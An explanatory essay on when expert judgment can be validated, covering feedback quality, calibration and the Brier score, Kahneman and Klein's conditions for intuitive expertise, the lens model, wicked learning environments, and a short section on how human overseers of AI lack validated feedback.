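# When expert judgment can be validated: domains with rich and poor feedback, and the oversight of AI

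## What does it mean to validate an expert, and what counts as feedback?

An expert, such as a physician, weather forecaster, auditor or political analyst, is someone whose judgment other people rely on because they cannot easily judge as well themselves. We validate an expert by comparing the expert's judgments with what turned out to be true and finding them more accurate than those of a novice, a simple rule or a guess. In some occupations this comparison is almost automatic. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday, the forecaster and everyone who heard the forecast know by Wednesday whether it rained. In other occupations hardly anybody makes the comparison, because the results don't exist or nobody collects them.

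Psychologists have long disagreed about how far experts deserve trust. One school, which grew out of research on errors of judgment, has stressed how often reputed experts do no better than beginners, while another, which studies firefighters and similar professionals at work, has stressed how much they get right. Larrick and Feiler (2015) review both schools in a handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*. They find that a consensus has emerged since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify. The two main conditions are feedback and a task that is at least partly predictable.

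### Reputation and performance

People usually identify experts by their credentials, their years of experience, or their reputation among peers. Researchers have often done the same. Ericsson, Perez and colleagues recount in *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance* that early studies of expertise selected people who had more than ten years of experience or whom their peers had nominated, because objective performance was hard to measure in most fields. Larrick and Feiler adapt a stricter definition from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. They define expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance on the tasks of that domain. The performance must be reproducible because luck affects almost every outcome. An analyst who calls three elections correctly may be skilled or may have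 been lucky, and only further elections can show which.

They use an astrologer to show what goes wrong without the performance requirement. An astrologer can master an elaborate system, apply it consistently and explain it eloquently, even though the predictions bear no relation to reality. A researcher who studied only how astrologers reason would find many differences between masters and apprentices. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, makes the same distinction for people who state probabilities. A set of forecasts can obey every axiom of probability theory, which he calls internal consistency, and still be worthless for anticipating events. He calls the match with events external correspondence.

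*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found no statistically significant correlation between reputation and accuracy in any of six workshops, which involved 123 professionals from medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields. Participants rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would do on factual questions about the group's subject, then answered five to ten such questions. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, with an overall correlation of 0.85, even in workshops where most people had only just met and had heard about a minute of introduction from each colleague. The correlation between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops before discussion, and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative figure means that more respected people came closer to the truth.

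The study is too small to prove that status is worthless as a predictor of performance. The groups had 13 to 25 members, and in a group of 20 a correlation must be about 0.44 or more to be statistically significant at the usual level. After discussion, five of the six correlations were in the expected direction. But the participants' agreement about the ranking was much stronger than the ranking's correlation with performance.

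Years of experience are no better a guide. Ericsson and colleagues call them a poor predictor of objective professional performance. They cite a review of physicians in which heart patients were less likely to survive the longer ago their physician had graduated, with other relevant variables held constant. This may reflect what older physicians learned at medical school more than any loss of ability, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice alone makes a better doctor.

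Measuring performance directly requires a criterion, an independent outcome or answer against which to score a judgment. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) call it a gold standard in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. Researchers can use a convenient criterion in place of the right one without noticing. Ericsson and colleagues describe psychological tests from the Second World War that predicted which candidates would drop out of accelerated pilot training. When Captain John Jenkins compared the graduates' test scores with their performance in combat, none of the tests predicted combat performance to any marked degree. A later US Department of Defense project gave hands-on job tests to thousands of enlisted men and women, and found that supervisors' ratings of the same people correlated with those tests at only about 0.2 on average. A supervisor's rating is itself an expert opinion,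 so a researcher who uses it as the criterion is again relying partly on reputation. Skill counts as validated when the expert has been accurate on cases where the answer comes from another source, and has been accurate again on new cases.

### The properties of feedback

Feedback is information about how a judgment turned out, in a form that someone can compare with the judgment. Its quality varies widely, and Larrick and Feiler give examples of several ways it can be inadequate.

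The most obvious way feedback varies is in speed. Weather forecasters find out within 24 hours whether it rained, while political forecasters may wait years. Feedback also varies in clarity. Weather forecasters use the same measure of rain every day, but two analysts can watch the same government fall and disagree about whether a prediction of "instability" was correct. Even quick, clear feedback can be incomplete. A manager sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. A shopkeeper who sells out knows that demand exceeded his stock, but not by how much. In experiments on this problem, people came to underestimate average demand even after training in the basic principles and with money at stake.

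The number of similar cases also varies. A weather forecaster repeats nearly the same task daily for years, whereas most people get a single try at a big decision. Lastly, the outcome may depend on what the expert did. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a patient's recovery depends on the illness, the treatment the physician chose after diagnosing it, and the patient's own behaviour. A good recovery is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

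A field can do well on some of these properties and badly on others. Emergency physicians see the short-term result of a treatment within hours but often never learn the long-term one. "Feedback-rich" and "feedback-poor" are therefore two ends of a range. Practitioners in a feedback-rich domain soon learn the results of many similar judgments, and those results are unambiguous. In a feedback-poor domain, results are late, rare, ambiguous, limited to a selected part of the cases, or missing altogether.

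Good feedback cannot create skill where there is nothing to learn. Someone guessing tosses of a fair coin can get immediate, unambiguous and complete feedback as many times as she likes and never improve. This is why the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in their 2009 paper, also require an environment regular enough to learn from.

### Forming a skill and proving it

Practitioners need to see the outcomes of their judgments so they can adjust and develop skill. Anyone trying to prove that practitioners have this skill needs to see the outcomes too. Weather forecasters and outside researchers can both consult the same rainfall record, but in other cases only the practitioner or only the tester may see the outcomes.

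Ambulance crews sometimes learn outcomes that someone testing their judgment would not see. *Pre-hospital stroke recognition in a UK centralised stroke system*, a study based on interviews and focus groups, found that crews received no formal feedback when a patient they had brought in as a stroke case turned out to have something else. The service did have a formal feedback mechanism for heart attacks, and crews spoke well of it. For strokes, many tried to set up informal channels. A paramedic who asks hospital colleagues what became of a patient may well get better at recognising strokes, but nobody could demonstrate the improvement from those conversations, because they leave no record and are probably skewed towards memorable cases.

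The reverse situation, in which a tester could learn the outcome but the practitioner does not, is common in medicine. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on how physicians keep up their skills, notes that a misdiagnosed patient may never receive the right diagnosis, and that if another doctor does find it, the first may not hear of it. Physicians often learn of their errors by accident, from a chance meeting with a colleague or from a malpractice subpoena. Yet in many cases the outcome is in the records of another ward or hospital. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* describes a system called LOOP, designed to link those outcomes to the clinicians who first saw the patients.

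A researcher with access to such records could take a thousand diagnoses by one physician, look up what the patients turned out to have, and score the diagnoses. The physician's lack of feedback is a reason to doubt her skill, but she may be accurate anyway, because medical training passes on what thousands of earlier studies found, which Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. She may also be wrong a third of the time without knowing it. The researcher can't tell which is true from her confidence but can check it against the records, and can then give her the same data as feedback. However, hospitals now perform few autopsies, so some errors never enter any record.

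Some judgments cannot be checked against an outcome. Weiss and colleagues ask what outcome could reflect the quality of a film review, an instructor's grade, or a magistrate's sentence. One could track whether the offender commits another crime, but preventing crime is only one purpose of a sentence. Other judgments can be checked only after a delay. A forecast about the year 2050 has a right answer, but nobody can use it yet.

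### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Many experts give probabilities, and a single outcome seldom proves a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, 70% may still have been the right forecast. Testers therefore check many forecasts together for two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out positive than to cases that do not.

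The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn W. Brier introduced in 1950. For each case, take the forecast f as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome d as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over all N cases:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − d)²

Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong.

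Suppose it rains on 7 of 10 days. A forecaster who says 70% every day is off by 0.3 on each rainy day and by 0.7 on each dry day. Her score, the average squared error, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% every day scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if he had said 50% every day. Yates gives the general rule that anyone who always states the same probability c, for an event that happens in a proportion p of cases, scores p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This score is best when c equals the base rate p, the overall frequency of the event, because the second term is then zero.

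The woman who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic, because she gives dry and rainy days the same number. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) separates calibration from the ability to tell days apart by splitting the Brier score into two parts that add up to it. It first groups the days that received the same forecast. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the forecast and the actual frequency of rain in its group. The refinement part is the average variance of the weather within the groups, which is low when the days in each group turned out alike. Four forecasters would score as follows on the same ten days.

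| Forecasts over the ten days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% every day | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 100% on five days, all rainy; 40% on the other five, two of them rainy | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 60% on each of the seven rainy days; 50% on each of the three dry days | 0.187 | 0 | 0.187 |

The forecaster who says 60% before every rainy day and 50% before every dry one is very poorly calibrated, but she beats the one who always says 70%, because her numbers separate the days perfectly. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use her forecasts to predict rain without error. Yates gives a more extreme example, a market analyst whose stocks always rise when he gives them a 20% chance and never rise when he gives them 70%. Yates writes that a smart investor should prefer this analyst to one who is merely calibrated.

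Another reason not to test experts by calibration alone is that good calibration doesn't require expertise. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a person who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does. No such procedure guarantees a low refinement score, because that requires knowing which days are alike. Poor calibration is also fairly easy to repair. Foster and Hart show that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration part in the long run. This repair requires the outcomes of those earlier days, so it isn't available in a field where outcomes never arrive.

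Brier scores from different sets of cases cannot be compared directly. In another of Yates's examples, a diagnostician who scores 0.13 does worse than a constant forecast of the disease rate among his patients, while a second, whose score of 0.23 looks much worse, does slightly better than the same kind of forecast. Only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, so forecasting 10% for every patient would have scored 0.09. Among the second one's patients 45% had it, and forecasting 45% for every patient would have scored about 0.25. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. Yates asked 38 people at two universities to forecast 20 college basketball games, of which the home team won 65%. Only nine of them beat the score of a constant 65% forecast, and fifteen did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. How well they said they knew the teams had almost no relation to their scores.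 They were amateurs, as Yates points out, and professionals might judge their own knowledge better.

### Oversight of AI

The same problem now arises for the people and models that check the work of artificial intelligence. An oversight task involves judging whether an AI system's output or conduct is correct, safe or useful. Some tasks have a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct without expert opinion, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics, but many do not. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI systems that act on their own, notes that the steps of a mathematical argument can have verifiable answers, while open-ended work by such systems often lacks them. The overseer then has no ground truth, meaning an independently established answer, to compare with. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes the concern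 that people may no longer be able to verify AI outputs efficiently as tasks grow more complex. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one of the protocols proposed for it in production. In practice, a human reviewer often judges the work instead, and that reviewer needs validation like any other expert. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that people frequently cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the human verifies or how anyone tracks the human's accuracy. The question is whether those who oversee AI without a verifier are in the position of the weather forecaster, the physician or the film critic, and how delayed outcomes, or substitutes for outcomes,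 can improve that position.

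## When does experience produce skilled judgment?

Kahneman and Klein came from the two rival schools, but they gave a joint answer to this question in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had looked for ways to help executives rely on it. They expected to disagree, but they report that they agreed on most of the issues that mattered and that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional.

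### Firefighters, nurses and army officers

Klein's school, known as naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, which mediocre players often didn't consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces.

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues asked how the commanders of firefighting companies make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The researchers expected each commander to weigh only two options. In fact the commanders usually came up with just one. Klein's name for this process is recognition-primed decision making, and it has five steps:

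1. The commander recognises the fire as similar to others he has fought or imagined, and a plausible course of action comes to mind.
2. He runs through that action in his head to see whether it would work in this fire.
3. If it seems to work, he carries it out.
4. If he finds a flaw, he changes the plan to remove it.
5. If he can't easily do so, he takes the next most plausible option and tests it the same way, until he reaches one that is acceptable.

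The first step is automatic and the second is deliberate, so the commanders relied on more than gut feeling. Researchers have since found the same strategy among system designers, military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations.

Two other researchers in this school, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers went through particular cases with them to identify the cues they had used. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses.

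Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, traces its scepticism about expert judgment to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who found that simple statistical formulas usually predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Kahneman read the book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After interviewing a candidate, he felt sure how that person would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity. In the school's first study, he and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two authors of statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for experiments. The experts answered intuitively and chose badly because they did not apply rules they certainly knew.

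The schools also hold experts to different standards. Kahneman's school compares a professional with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. Klein's compares professionals with one another and usually relies on colleagues to identify the experts. A fire captain counts as an expert if her colleagues say that a fire would have spread less had she been there. A clinician could therefore meet Klein's standard by outperforming novices but fail Kahneman's by performing worse than the formula.

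Peer opinion was a poor guide to accuracy in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, though firefighters may judge one another better because they have seen each other at work. Still, the evidence of skill is weaker for the commanders than for chess masters, whose ratings depend on wins and losses. The blood test provides an independent check on the nurses' judgments, but interviews about particular cases can't show how often a nurse suspected an infection that wasn't there.

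### Recognition and its two conditions

Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse sees that an infant is ill the same way she sees that a friend is tired. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to list the differences.

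If intuition is recognition, skilled intuition has two necessary conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, signs available at the time of judgment that reliably predict what happens later. Second, the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

The amount of practice needed varies greatly. A child doesn't need thousands of examples to recognise dogs. For chess masters, Kahneman and Klein estimate 10,000 hours, while Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives 30,000. Both credit the same source, Chase and Simon's 1973 work, so neither number should carry much weight. Experienced people can also meet cases their practice did not cover. Firefighters who enter a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports may be surrounded by valid cues they have never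 had a chance to learn.

An environment can be valid and still leave a lot to chance, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of poker. A good player can't know the next card, but she can learn which bets are favourable. Suppose she finds even-money bets that she wins 55% of the time. After ten such bets, she has about a one-in-four chance of being behind. After a thousand, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Her bets are favourable from the start, but she needs many hands to learn that they are, and an observer needs many hands to recognise her skill.

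By contrast, they describe the prices of individual stocks and long-term political events as close to "zero-validity" environments, in which outcomes are effectively unpredictable. For stocks, they argue that if traders could predict performance from public information, they would already have done so and the price would reflect it. For politics, they cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts and add a thought experiment: if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. They also mention what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked environments, where people learn the wrong lessons from experience.

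Kahneman and Klein set no threshold for the two conditions, and they disagree about cases in the middle. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that major strategic decisions, such as entering a market or buying a company, have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, even though they are not made in high-validity environments. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence and said he would trust intuition less than Klein would when a problem is fairly unique.

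### Which professions perform well

The psychologist James Shanteau had already tried to sort professions by how well their experts perform. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that the two schools reached different conclusions because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mostly tested experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly tested experts in static domains, such as physicists. He proposed that competence depends on domain knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a suitable task, and thought researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

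Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau's review found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He associated the following task features with good and poor performance.

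| Feature of the task | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| What experts judge | Things | Human behaviour |
| Stability of what they judge | Static | Changing |
| Agreement about what they are looking at | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Attitude to errors | People expect some | People expect few |
| Repetition | Similar tasks recur | Tasks are unique |
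| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective methods exist | Subjective only |
| Structure of the problem | Experts can break it into parts | Experts cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

Predictability, repetition and feedback correspond closely to Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The other features are harder to assess. The lists cover only 21 professions, and the ten features tend to occur together, so the lists can't show which features matter. Stable conditions are clearly not necessary, since firefighters and test pilots develop skilled judgment even though fires and aircraft in flight change from minute to minute.

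### Fractionated expertise and confidence

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Citing a personal communication from Shanteau, they say an auditor may be good at checking "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced.

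Musicians' expertise is also uneven across tasks. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, point out that a musician may be strong at playing from memory and weak at sight-reading or improvising, so no single test can measure musical expertise. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that being an expert performer can make someone a less accurate judge of competitors. Organisers who choose competition judges for their skill as performers assume that this skill makes them more accurate.

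When experts are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which is called fractionation, it is hard for anyone, including the experts, to see where the skill ends. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and often get short-term judgments right. The analyst gets ample feedback on those successes, but the feedback on failed long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. The analyst can then become confident about questions on which they have no skill.

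A wrong intuition also feels no different from a right one. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. Simple arithmetic would show that the right answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends much more on whether the information fits together than on how good it is. Several pieces of weak evidence that repeat one another can therefore make someone very confident.

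Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Their work gives them clear feedback and their mistakes have direct consequences, so an outsider would already have other reasons to trust them. Where feedback is poor, an outsider may not be able to tell from how an expert sounds whether the expert's confidence is justified.

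### Is the account circular?

One objection to the claim that skill requires a valid environment is that it may be impossible to refute. If we can tell which environments are valid only by seeing where experts succeed, any failure can be blamed on the environment. Kahneman and Klein come close to this reasoning when they discuss political forecasts. They write that the outcome of Tetlock's research was not obvious when he began, and that the experts' consistent failure to beat untrained newspaper readers "suggests that the problem is in the environment."

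That inference is risky, as another of their own examples shows. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would do well, but they overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. Someone who judged the environment by the scouts' record would have concluded that a player's potential was harder to predict than it was.

Researchers can avoid the circle by measuring validity without using the expert's judgments. The standard method is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. The researcher collects many cases, records the cues in each, and fits two formulas. One predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the expert's judgment from the same cues. The expert's accuracy r, which is the correlation between judgment and outcome, then breaks down as follows:

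r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcomes, so it measures how predictable the environment is from those cues. Rs measures how consistently the expert uses the cues. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and is high when the expert's weights on the cues are close to those in the first formula. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It can be positive if the expert notices something useful that is not in the formulas.

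If G and Rs are both 0.9 and C is zero, an expert's accuracy is 0.73 when Re is 0.9. When Re is 0.3, her accuracy is only 0.24, although she uses the cues just as well. Another expert with an accuracy of 0.24 where Re is 0.9 would be missing most of the information in the cues. Knowing Re therefore makes it possible to tell whether low accuracy comes from an unpredictable environment or from poor use of the cues.

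Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, compared forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The tasks differed much more than the forecasters did, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate its forecasts were. Kahneman and Klein's account requires this relationship, but the study covers only two tasks, both from a field with unusually good feedback.

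Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens-model results from 249 task environments in 86 papers. On average people were fairly accurate, and they could reach similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy and predictable environments. This supports the account in part, since it suggests that low accuracy in a noisy environment can come from the environment's limits. But it also suggests that people can learn to use weak cues reasonably well, so low validity may limit what a skill can achieve more than it prevents the skill from forming.

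Researchers can therefore establish validity before looking at the experts' record, but only where outcomes exist, because calculating Re requires them. High validity is easier to establish than zero validity, because a high Re confirmed on new cases shows that useful cues exist, while a low Re may mean only that the researcher recorded the wrong cues. A researcher who took cues only from the medical literature, for example, would have missed some of those the neonatal nurses were using. So "zero-validity" is best read as a claim that nobody has yet found a way to predict the outcomes. In the case of stocks, a separate argument about prices supports the claim.

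### Exceptions to the conditions

When nobody has measured the validity of an expert's judgments, one can still examine the task. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) recommends asking, before relying on someone's probabilities, whether the judge has had feedback, how long it took to arrive, whether the judge's own actions affect the result, whether the cases are related to one another, and whether anyone can check the judgments against an external standard. One can answer these questions without knowing how accurate the judge is, so the answers serve as a prediction of accuracy that could turn out wrong.

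Experience does not always produce skilled judgment, even with good feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands every week, with immediate and unambiguous results. Yet Wright and colleagues cite a study in which dealers were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occur. The study's researchers suggested that dealers have no reason to pay attention to those frequencies. If this is right, people need a motive to learn as well as an opportunity.

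Soil judges are a harder case, because they are on Shanteau's list of good performers. Bolger reports a study, co-authored by Shanteau, in which expert soil judges relied on irrelevant materials when classifying samples. Objective soil analyses are not hard to obtain, so the judges should have had plenty of opportunity to correct themselves. Bolger suggests that the irrelevant cues may be useful in other tasks they often do, or that the judges consulted them out of habit. Both explanations are plausible, but Bolger offers them after the fact.

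Shanteau counts insurance analysts among the good performers, but Bolger and his colleagues found that life insurance underwriters did not review any claim made more than five years after the policy began. The two jobs may differ, in which case "insurance" is too broad a category for either list, and the same may be true of "physicians" or "court judges."

The studies behind such lists have weaknesses. Bolger notes that many used very small samples, and that some tested people who were experts only by reputation or gave them artificial tasks. A review of 25 studies of auditors and accountants concluded that experience or familiar, everyday tasks reduced many of their biases. Some professions may therefore look worse than they are. But clinical psychologists probably do belong among the poor performers, at least for diagnostic judgments. A 1989 review of more than fifty comparisons found that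 training made them significantly more accurate but that years of experience added almost nothing.

The lists are a rough guide to where skill is likely, and are safer to apply to tasks than to whole professions. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) still uses task characteristics to explain why skill differs between fields. The exceptions are a bigger problem for Kahneman and Klein's stronger claim that valid cues and good feedback will eventually produce skill "in individuals of sufficient talent," because the dealers and soil judges had both. One could reply that they lacked talent or needed more time, but the same could be said of every failure.

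### Practice, talent and learning without outcomes

The role of talent is disputed. In 1993 K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that differences between performers in fields such as music largely reflect how much deliberate practice they have done. Deliberate practice is intensive work on specific skills, at first under a coach and later on one's own. According to Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016), this became the dominant view of expertise, but its rejection of any direct role for innate factors other than height and body size was controversial.

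Later researchers have been less willing to exclude talent. Gobet (2018), in *Future of Expertise Is Multidisciplinary*, includes both practice and innate factors among those that research has shown to be important. Kahneman and Klein likewise observe that not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. This dispute is mainly about why some people in a field become better than others. It largely doesn't affect the two conditions, because someone practising a skill needs to know whether each attempt was better than the last, and a stock picker could practise as hard as a violinist without finding out.

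A more direct challenge comes from emergency medicine. Robinson, Shalin and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, observed trainee and fully licensed emergency physicians at work. Unlike the trainees, the licensed physicians adapted how they set goals for patients and resolved uncertainty to circumstances such as the difficulty of the patient and the shift. The researchers conclude that this ability develops after formal training ends, in a job with little feedback about outcomes.

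Physicians do get some indirect feedback when patients return, specialists object to an admission, or a laboratory result surprises them. This may be enough to teach them how to run a shift and work with the rest of the hospital, since colleagues respond quickly on those matters. Comparing the two groups' behaviour can't show whether the feedback also teaches them to diagnose more accurately.

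## Why does experience sometimes teach the wrong lesson?

People can get prompt, clear and plentiful feedback and still learn something false. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before making his predictions, which were always right. Kahneman and Klein mention that he didn't wash his hands, so he was giving typhoid to the patients he examined.

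The story is an anecdote from a book by the medical writer Lewis Thomas, without case counts, but the mechanism is clear. The physician made the same kind of prediction many times, and each patient either developed typhoid or didn't. Seeing more patients would only strengthen his belief, because anyone he touched was likely to fall ill. To discover the mistake, he would have needed to predict typhoid in some patients without touching them, or touch some whose tongues looked healthy.

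Hogarth used this case in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes directly to the appropriate judgments or actions. Wicked environments therefore include feedback-poor domains, but also some where feedback is abundant. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article in the business publication Commoncog, points out that wickedness depends more on how a person learns than on the field. Diseases have valid signs, but Hogarth still counted the emergency room as a wicked environment because its staff rarely see how treatment turns out.

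### Learning in one setting and judging in another

In their 2015 paper, Hogarth and his co-authors made the idea more exact. People learn from one set of cases, the learning setting, and apply the lesson to another, the target setting. Textbook statistics assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population, but in practice they often differ. The paper sorts the possible relationships between the two settings into six types, using the example of a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants.

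| Environment | How past cases relate to the cases she must now judge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| Kind | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| Wicked | Past cases leave out some of the present ones | She never hired low scorers, so she doesn't know how they would perform |
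| Wicked | Past cases include some that no longer occur | The local university has lowered its standards and the best candidates have stopped applying, but she hasn't noticed |
| Wicked | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people she hired had excellent mentors, who improved their performance |
| Wicked | They have nothing in common | She judges by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance |

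According to Hogarth and colleagues, people usually assume that the setting in which they learn matches the setting in which they apply what they learned. This simple assumption often works well enough when a decision needs only a rough answer. Even when someone knows that cases are missing from her experience, it is unclear, even in theory, how she should correct for them.

In the "hot stove" effect, a person avoids an option after one bad result and so never finds out whether that result was typical. Undeserved bad impressions therefore tend to last longer than undeserved good ones, which further experience can correct. Suppose 70% of a college's graduates would do well in a job. If a manager's first hire from the college is one of the other 30%, she may never hire another, and her low opinion will last. If the first hire does well, she will hire more and learn that some do badly.

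Hogarth and colleagues call a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate inference. That seems too strong, since they also note that predictions can be less accurate in a very noisy kind environment than in a wicked one with missing cases. Whether the manager needs a kind environment also depends on what she wants to know. If she has hired only people who scored above 10 on the test, her records are a good guide to how the next applicant with a score of 15 will perform, but she can't tell from them whether 10 was the right cutoff.

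### The funder who never sees the rejected

Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn had examined this problem much earlier in *Confidence in judgment* (1978). They asked why the illusion of validity, the kind of unjustified confidence Kahneman had in his assessments of officer candidates, persists in experienced people. They argued in part that people who accept some cases and reject others usually see results only for the cases they accepted.

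Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and has money for 200. She has no skill at choosing, so her choices are no better than random. If 70% of all applicants would succeed with funding, about 140 of her 200 will succeed. She sees 140 successes and 60 failures, and may well conclude that she is good at choosing. She doesn't see that about 560 of the 800 applicants she rejected, also 70%, would have succeeded with funding.

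If 70% of the applicants someone selects turn out to be good, she could be very skilled or worse than chance, depending on what share of all the applicants were good.

| Applicants in 1,000 who would succeed if funded | Successes among the 200 she funds | Would-be successes among the 800 she rejects | Her skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 140 (70%) | 760 (95%) | Worse than chance |
| 700 | 140 (70%) | 560 (70%) | None |
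| 400 | 140 (70%) | 260 (32.5%) | Considerable |

The funder can't look up how the projects she rejected would have done with her money. This would be true even if she had a perfect memory and no hindsight bias, which is the tendency to believe after the fact that an outcome was foreseeable. Some people can check on the options they rejected. For example, an investor who declines to buy a listed stock can look up its price a year later.

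She could still follow up the rejected applicants to see how they managed without funding, but a treatment effect, the influence of the decision itself on the outcome, can distort the comparison. Suppose that any applicant has a 50% chance of success without funding and a 70% chance with it. The unskilled funder again sees 140 successes among the 200 she funds, and finds 400 among the 800 she rejected, or 50%. Her choices seem to have beaten the rejects by 20 percentage points, but the money accounts for the whole difference, since about 100 of her 200 would have succeeded without it.

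A different funder might have real skill at picking applicants but give money that makes no difference to their chances. Of her 1,000 applicants, 540 will succeed. She picks 200, of whom 140 succeed, and the other 400 successes are among the 800 she rejects. Even if she follows up every applicant, her records will be identical to the unskilled funder's.

Either funder could find out which she is by giving grants to 100 more applicants chosen at random from the same pool. If her results are due entirely to the money, about 70 of the 100 will succeed, as many as among her own choices. If she is skilled at choosing applicants, only about 54 will.

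### Selective labels

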